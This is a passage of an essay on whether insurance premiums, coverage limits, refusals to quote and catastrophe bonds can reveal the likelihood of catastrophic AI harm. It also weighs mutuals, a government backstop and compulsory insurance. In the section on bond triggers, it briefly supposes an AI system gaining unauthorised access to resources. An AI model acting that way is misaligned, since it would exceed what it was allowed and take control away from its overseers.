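Trout explains the mixed record by distinguishing risks that insurers recognise but can't measure precisely from risks they never considered. Insurers had not considered terrorism on the scale of 11 September 2001. They had included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, then had to pay $32.5 billion. They responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices steeply, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The loss of cover froze construction projects and grounded aircraft, according to Trout and colleagues. A similar distinction applies to COVID-19. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well, while many property insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily on business interruption cover. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts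 ruled that they did not.

The distinction between recognised risks and those nobody had considered is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. Before 2001, insurers knew about terrorism and had paid for attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had not considered an attack so much larger. Ransomware was also familiar before 2020, yet Trout attributes insurers' losses from it to an unforeseen pandemic. If every bad surprise counts as a risk that nobody had considered, the claim that insurers price recognised risks well becomes almost impossible to disprove. Insurers' exposure was also limited in the successful cases. Nuclear insurers had a cap on what they could owe, and cyber insurers used exclusions and low limits for the worst scenarios.

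### Which conditions AI shares

The table compares four conditions that affected how well insurers could price these risks. It separates the companies that build the most advanced models from the much larger number that use AI.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Cyber insurance | Frontier AI developers | Businesses that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured firms | Few, with similar plants | Many and varied | Very few | Many and varied |
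| Pace of change | Slow | Fast | Very fast | Fast |
| Access for inspectors | Regular visits by engineers | Mostly questionnaires and scans | Limited, with more outside audits planned | Audits of some systems |
| Adversaries | Rarely the main cause of loss | The main cause of loss | Important for misuse | Important for some losses |

Frontier AI developers resemble nuclear operators mainly in being few enough that an insurer could assign a team of engineers to each. *Catastrophic Liability (2025)* calls civil nuclear power the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. An engineer who inspects a reactor can expect it to be much the same a year later, whereas an AI developer may have replaced its main model several times by then, and no American law gives an insurer's engineers the right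 to examine the new one.

The causes of loss differ too. Equipment faults led to about 61% of unplanned reactor shutdowns between 1984 and 1987, and human error to another 25%. Engineers can estimate how often valves fail because those failures, unlike criminal attacks, don't come from someone looking for weaknesses in the safety system. AI developers face both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. An insurer might learn how often an agent deletes the wrong file, but a good safety record would be much less useful for predicting what happens when attackers find a new way to misuse the same agent.

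Nuclear insurers could also agree on what they were insuring, because a damaged core or a release of radiation is a recognisable event. By contrast, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what would count as an "AI incident". Without a clear definition, two insurers could charge different premiums for what looks like the same cover, even if they agreed about the danger.

Businesses that use AI are closer to cyber insurance customers on every condition in the table. Their claims should be frequent enough for insurers to notice within a year or two that the average price is wrong, as cyber insurers did after 2020. Insurers will have no comparable run of claims to correct the price of an AI catastrophe. Underwriters can already name dangers such as an AI-assisted biological attack, as they could name terrorism in 2000, but older policies that don't mention AI still include no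 specific charge for them.

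## What premiums, limits and bond prices reveal about AI risk

Insurers rarely publish their estimates of AI risk, so outsiders have to infer them from what insurers charge, how much cover they sell and which risks they refuse. Researchers did this for nuclear power using the premiums that reactor owners paid. It is harder for AI because most premiums are private and the largest risks have no premium.

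### Working backwards from a premium

Suppose an AI policy with a $10 million limit costs $300,000 a year, or 3% of the limit. If every claim would use up the whole limit and the insurer expects claims to take 60% of the premium, the calculation is:

Chance of a full loss = $300,000 × 0.60 ÷ $10 million = 1.8%

If the insurer expects claims to take only 20% of the premium, the implied chance is 0.6%, compared with 1.8% if it expects them to take 60%. Both shares are plausible, because cyber insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%, and an insurer that knows little about a risk may add much more to the premium for uncertainty and capital. Without knowing the loading, which is the part of the premium not meant for claims, we can therefore only place the chance between 0.6% and 1.8%.

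The loading is only one of the unknowns. Each row of this table changes one fact in the 60% example and keeps the rest the same.

| What might be different | Revised estimate |
|---|---|
| Heavy loadings leave only 20% of the premium for claims | 0.6% chance of a full loss |
| The insurer wants market share and expects claims to cost 110% of the premium | 3.3% chance of a full loss |
| The average claim is $1 million | 0.18 claims a year |
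| Exclusions remove a third of the expected loss | 2.7% chance of a full loss from any cause |
| Only one harmful event in five leads to a successful claim | 9% chance of a harmful event |

The last two rows matter even if the insurer estimates its own claims perfectly, because it has no reason to charge for harm it won't pay for. A court ruling can also raise the premium without making the AI systems more dangerous.

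Adverse selection can instead make premiums overstate the risk of a typical AI user, because those premiums reflect the careless companies that still buy cover.

Comparing two premiums avoids some of these problems. If an insurer charges one company $300,000 and another $450,000 for the same cover, and adds the same percentage loading to both, the second company's expected loss is 50% higher whatever the loading is. The comparison is only useful if the insurer has examined both AI systems.

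Changes in price over time are harder to interpret. Trout and colleagues describe the insurance cycle, in which premiums rise when capital is scarce and fall when it is plentiful and insurers compete for business. A 30% fall in AI premiums could therefore mean that AI has become safer or that investors have put more money into insurance.

### Limits and layers

Large companies often buy cover in layers, together called a tower. One insurer might pay the first $10 million of a loss and another the next $10 million. Suppose the first layer costs $300,000, the second costs $100,000, and both insurers expect claims to take 60% of the premium. The implied chance of using up the layer is then 1.8% for the first and 0.6% for the second, so a third of the losses that exhaust the first layer would also exhaust the second. But insurers usually need more capital for rare losses, so the second insurer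 may expect claims to take a smaller share of its premium. If that share is 30%, the chance of using up the second layer is 0.3%, or one in six of the losses that exhaust the first.

The price of a single low-limit policy reveals little about the tail of the loss distribution. Prices for several layers of coverage would be useful evidence about the tail, but only up to the top layer's limit.

The size of the limit alone is weaker evidence of AI risk. If an insurer raises its maximum from $25 million to $50 million, it may have become more confident about AI, found another reinsurer to share the risk, or responded to customers whose contracts require more cover. A low limit can also be the buyer's choice.

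### Harm beyond what a developer can pay

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

A developer with $20 billion in assets and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in harm would create $200 million of expected harm a year. Its expected liability would be only $20 million a year, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $20 billion. A safeguard that halved the chance would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $10 million. If the safeguard cost $30 million a year, the developer would lose money by adopting it.

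The same problem limits what we can learn from a premium. The developer's owners might insure the $20 billion they could lose, but they would have little reason to buy more, because further cover would mainly benefit the victims. Even an accurate premium for that $20 billion would reflect only a tenth of the expected harm.

Trout asks whether insurance could solve this problem for frontier developers. He finds that the largest property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions. A company might get at most $20 billion of coverage by combining several. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay $20 billion without insurance. Trout therefore expects insurance to help mainly with smaller developers, whose assets are mostly software and staff that creditors can't easily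 sell.

Trout counted Anthropic among the smaller start-ups, with revenue of about $2 billion a year, but a company can leave that group quickly. Trout and colleagues later cited a June 2026 report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year. For the richest developers, the judgment-proof problem begins at losses far larger than any policy covers, so we can't use premiums to estimate the risk of those losses.

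### What frontier developers can buy

Frontier developers buy many of the same types of insurance as other technology companies. Trout reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen by 2025, such as hallucinations and copyright violations. He considers it nearly certain that these policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for a single underlying error. With a $5 million limit per claim, a data breach that led to 50 lawsuits would cost the insurer at most $5 million.

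In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Outsiders can't estimate the risk from the amount of cover without knowing the premium. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself and had discussed forming a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive's premium wouldn't help outsiders estimate the risk either, because OpenAI would be paying itself.

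More recently, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its initial public offering in October 2026 that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The same article reports that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover such an incident. Insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit, and rising costs for directors and officers insurance.

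Liberty's head of cyber insurance called Anthropic's warning about catastrophic AI risk in its IPO filing "a signal", according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*. The warning is better evidence of how large a loss could be than of how likely it is, because investors can sue a company that leaves a known danger out of its prospectus, so companies list serious risks even if they think them unlikely. The rising cost of directors and officers insurance is also ambiguous evidence of AI risk, because selling shares to the public exposes any company's directors to more lawsuits.

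### What a refusal to quote shows

An insurer refuses a risk when the lowest premium it would accept is more than the buyer would pay. The refusal alone doesn't show how likely the insurer thinks a loss is. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover and would pay up to $100 million a year for it. An insurer that sees a 2% chance of a full loss each year expects to pay $20 million a year in claims. If it must also hold the other $980 million as capital at an annual cost of 10%, it needs $118 million before expenses, so it refuses. An insurer that sees a 12% chance would also refuse, because its expected loss alone is $120 million.

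An insurer's refusal to cover an AI developer shows only that the insurer finds the risk unattractive at the available price. The insurer may have no estimate of the risk, or it may worry that the developer knows about a danger it has not disclosed.

Ships can lose insurance cover for very different reasons. CSIS explains that nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. When sanctions cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, Iran's exports fell sharply, although the ships were no more likely to have an accident. In March 2026, insurers removed war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz because the danger had increased. An outsider who saw only the loss of cover might have treated the two events as the same kind of evidence.

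When an insurer withdraws cover, that is generally more informative than if it had never offered it, because something must have changed. For AI, the most informative event would be an insurer dropping one developer while continuing to cover similar developers on the same terms.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Catastrophe bonds could produce a public price for risks that are too large for ordinary policies. Insurers developed them in the 1990s to pass losses from hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. The company that wants protection, called the sponsor, sets up a separate company that issues the bond to investors and holds their money as collateral, typically in safe assets (Burnecki, Teuerle and Zdeb, 2025, *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions*).

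For a $400 million bond, the sponsor might pay investors 12% a year, or $48 million, on top of the interest the collateral earns. This extra payment is the spread. Investors get their $400 million back when the bond ends, usually after three years, unless the catastrophe specified in the contract occurs. In that case, some or all of the collateral goes to the sponsor. The collateral is set aside from the start, so the sponsor doesn't have to worry that an insurer will go bankrupt after the disaster.

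The condition for payment is called the trigger. Burnecki and colleagues list four kinds:

- the sponsor's actual losses
- a physical measurement, such as wind speed
- total losses across the insurance industry
- losses that an outside firm calculates with a model

A specialist modelling firm usually estimates the expected loss before the sale. If the estimate is 2% a year and the spread is 12%, the spread is six times the expected loss. Most of the spread compensates investors for the chance of a very large loss and for doubts about the 2% estimate.

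Burnecki and colleagues adjust for investors' dislike of risk with a formula called the Wang transform. For a bond that loses everything if the trigger occurs, it can be written as:

Spread = Φ[Φ⁻¹(actual chance) + λ]

Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. λ is the market price of risk, and a higher λ means investors want more compensation for the same chance of loss. At a spread of 12%, the actual chance of loss is 4.7% if λ is 0.5 and 1.5% if λ is 1.0. An outsider's estimate would therefore span a threefold range, as with the insurance premium.

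The prices of past bonds help narrow that range for hurricanes. Investors and sponsors completed 93 catastrophe bonds and related deals in 2024, and sales of the main type of catastrophe bond reached a record $17.2 billion. AI bonds would have no such price history.

### The case for AI catastrophe bonds

In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose that frontier developers sponsor bonds against large AI disasters. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that as compensation for risk, for a spread of 10% to 14%. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

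The 2% is the paper's assumption, not a market estimate. The paper reports that additional compensation on past bonds has been roughly two to five times the expected loss. At a spread of 12%, the expected loss would be 4% if the additional compensation were twice the expected loss, and 1.7% if it were six times.

Bond prices would have advantages over premiums as a measure of AI risk. Investors could trade the bonds, so prices could change within hours of a near miss, while an annual premium stays the same until renewal. Investors would also have their own money at stake. If several developers issued bonds with the same trigger, price differences would show which ones investors considered riskier.

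Reti and Weil would also link each developer's payments to an independent index of its safety practices. This would reward safer developers, but the index's formula would set part of each payment. An outsider would learn more from the price at which investors later traded the bond, because that price would show whether they thought the developer was paying enough.

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose similar bonds for unpredictable behaviour by today's AI systems. Investors would judge each system's expected impact and how predictably it behaves, and demand a higher return from developers of riskier systems.

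Some supporters of these bonds would benefit from them. One supporter, Daniel Reti, is chief executive of Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers profile.

### Triggers, modelling firms and better-informed developers

The first obstacle is the lack of an accepted trigger. Leung and colleagues point out that an outage or the withdrawal of a model may be only weakly related to insurers' losses. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites the CrowdStrike outage as an example of how a measured trigger can differ from the actual loss.

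The price of a bond reflects investors' estimate of the chance that its trigger will go off, which may differ from the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the trigger detects half of catastrophes, and it has a separate 1% chance each year of going off by mistake. The annual chance of a payment is then about 1.5%, so even investors who knew all these figures would price the bond for a 1.5% risk.

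The AI Frontiers article discusses three kinds of bond trigger. Court awards would match the developer's liability well, but a lawsuit can last longer than a three-year bond. A technical measurement, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster but might not reliably indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on industry-wide AI losses would avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but would give investors less information about any one developer.

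Developers also know more about their systems than investors do, so investors would charge extra to allow for adverse selection. Trout and colleagues conclude that a bond can't replace standards, audits and underwriting, because investors still need someone to assess the risk. They report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because setting aside the full amount in advance is expensive.

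Investors would probably rely on a modelling firm for that assessment, as they do for hurricanes. But hurricane modellers have records of many past storms, while an AI modeller would have to choose most of the important probabilities. If all investors started from the same firm's estimate and multiplied it by six, the bond price would reflect only that firm's opinion.

AI bonds would probably also lose money when other investments did. Reti and Weil acknowledge that a serious AI disaster would probably cause shares in AI companies to fall, whereas a hurricane has little effect on most shares. Investors would want a higher return for taking this risk, so outsiders who used the bond's price to estimate the chance of a disaster would overestimate it unless they could correct for the extra return.

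Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. This argument has the same weakness as inferring risk from an insurer's refusal. Investors might refuse because they think catastrophe is likely, but they might also distrust the trigger or the model, or already own too many shares in AI companies.

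### Six ways to cover the failure of a shared model

Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements for covering the failure of a shared foundation model by which obstacle to insurance each one reduces. The table lists the arrangements in the order Leung and colleagues expect them to form, and the last column adds whether outsiders would see a price.

| Arrangement | What it makes easier | Main difficulty | Public price |
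|---|---|---|---|
| Promises by AI providers to cover certain customer claims | Predicting some legal costs, especially for copyright | Losses still strike many customers at once | No, the cost is part of the product's price |
| Using models from several providers | Keeping losses independent | The backup has to work in practice | No |
| A captive or mutual for businesses that use AI | Affordable cover, because members pay ordinary losses themselves | Members need similar risks | Usually not |
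| A reinsurance pool | Sharing correlated losses among insurers | Defining which AI users belong in it | Only if the pool publishes its rates |
| A catastrophe bond | Moving very large losses to investors | No accepted trigger | Yes |
| A government backstop | Covering losses beyond private capital | Political support and moral hazard | Only if the government charges a fee |

Providers already offer some of these promises, and businesses can buy from more than one provider. Leung and colleagues expect the later arrangements to need more incident data and perhaps a loss large enough to persuade insurers and governments that they are necessary. The arrangements most likely to exist soon would therefore reveal the least about risk.

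### A mutual for developers

Leung and colleagues' mutual would insure businesses that use AI. Trout and colleagues propose one that would insure frontier developers, with help from ordinary insurers and reinsurers, and argue that it could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone.

Members would have a financial reason to watch each other, as they do in the nuclear utilities' mutual. If five developers split a $10 billion loss equally, four of them would each pay $2 billion for the fifth's mistake. Their engineers would also understand the risk better than most underwriters do. But members may not want rivals to inspect their unreleased models. If they set premiums by revenue to avoid an argument, even published premiums would reveal little about safety.

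Friedman (2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damages, which would create a similar incentive. According to Trout and colleagues, the rest of the industry would pay whatever damages the responsible company could not. This would reduce the judgment-proof problem without requiring the industry to form a mutual, but careful companies would pay for careless ones.

### A government backstop

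The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program offers one model for a backstop. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains that the program requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover. After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible that depends on its premiums, and above a threshold the government pays most of the remaining losses. If total insured losses stay below a legal limit, the government must recover much or all of what it paid through surcharges on later premiums.

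Insurers don't pay in advance for this terrorism protection, so it has no price that outsiders could use to estimate the risk. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the layered arrangement used to insure nuclear power.

The terrorism insurance program runs a yearly exercise that estimates the cost of imagined attacks. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% of relevant insurers respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The estimate for an earlier scenario, about attacks on nuclear plants, was more than $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for AI, and report that the whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

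If the government collected insurers' estimates of what an AI disaster would cost them, it would have one of the numbers missing when calculating the chance of a disaster from a premium. For example, if insurers estimated a cost of $20 billion, charged $100 million a year for that risk, and expected 60% of the premium to go to claims, the implied chance would be 0.3% a year. But the government would also have to collect the premiums, and insurers would have to charge separately for AI.

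In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge each developer according to its risk. The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would score the survey with the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and earns more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if experts predicted that 15% would put the yearly chance of a disaster above 1%, but 30% did, those who gave that answer would receive a bonus.

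The government could publish these fees, and they would apply to risks that have no market price, but they would still be survey results. The scoring method gives experts a reason to report what they believe, but it can't correct an error that most of them share. Developers would also save money if the fees were low, and that saving could outweigh any bonus for honesty.

### Compulsory insurance

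Some laws already require insurance for some uses of AI. California, for example, requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they can cover $5 million in claims through insurance, a bond or their own money. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission left that requirement out of its 2022 draft law on AI liability and withdrew the draft in 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to buy insurance.

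Trout argues for a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophes rather than a broad one with low limits. Developers already have reasons to prevent ordinary failures, because customers leave and injured people sue. Insurers also sell cover for many of these losses. Catastrophes that harm outsiders are different because developers may neglect safety research whose benefits competitors would share, and may rush to gain customers before rivals do. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

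His preferred mandate would require a few large developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage them to use one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, and forbid captives that insure only their own parent company. A single insurer would have enough money and information to employ specialists and compare developers. It also couldn't lose customers to a competitor with weaker safety requirements.

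A common objection to insurance is moral hazard, the risk that insured companies take less care. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, this danger is real, but insurers can still reduce harm when companies had too little reason to be careful before they were insured. Whether insurers would do so for frontier AI depends on how well they could monitor developers and how much of each loss developers still had to pay.

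Trout considers three other objections: that insurers can't price the risk, that the insurance lobby would have too much influence, and that insurance would crowd out direct regulation. Crowding out is a particular danger if legislators treat an insurance certificate as proof of safety. The pricing objection is more serious under a mandate, because a developer that couldn't get a quote would have to stop, even if insurers refused only because they couldn't price the risk. If the government forced insurers to accept every developer, the premium might reflect a political compromise.

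An insurance mandate would make premiums more informative in one respect, because careful developers couldn't leave the pool. But with a single insurer, outsiders couldn't compare its prices with a competitor's to see whether its estimates were unusual. The law could require the insurer to publish each developer's premium, limit and exclusions, and the share of the premium it expects to pay in claims. Outsiders could then calculate the insurer's expected loss for each developer without guessing the loading, though only for losses the policy covers.
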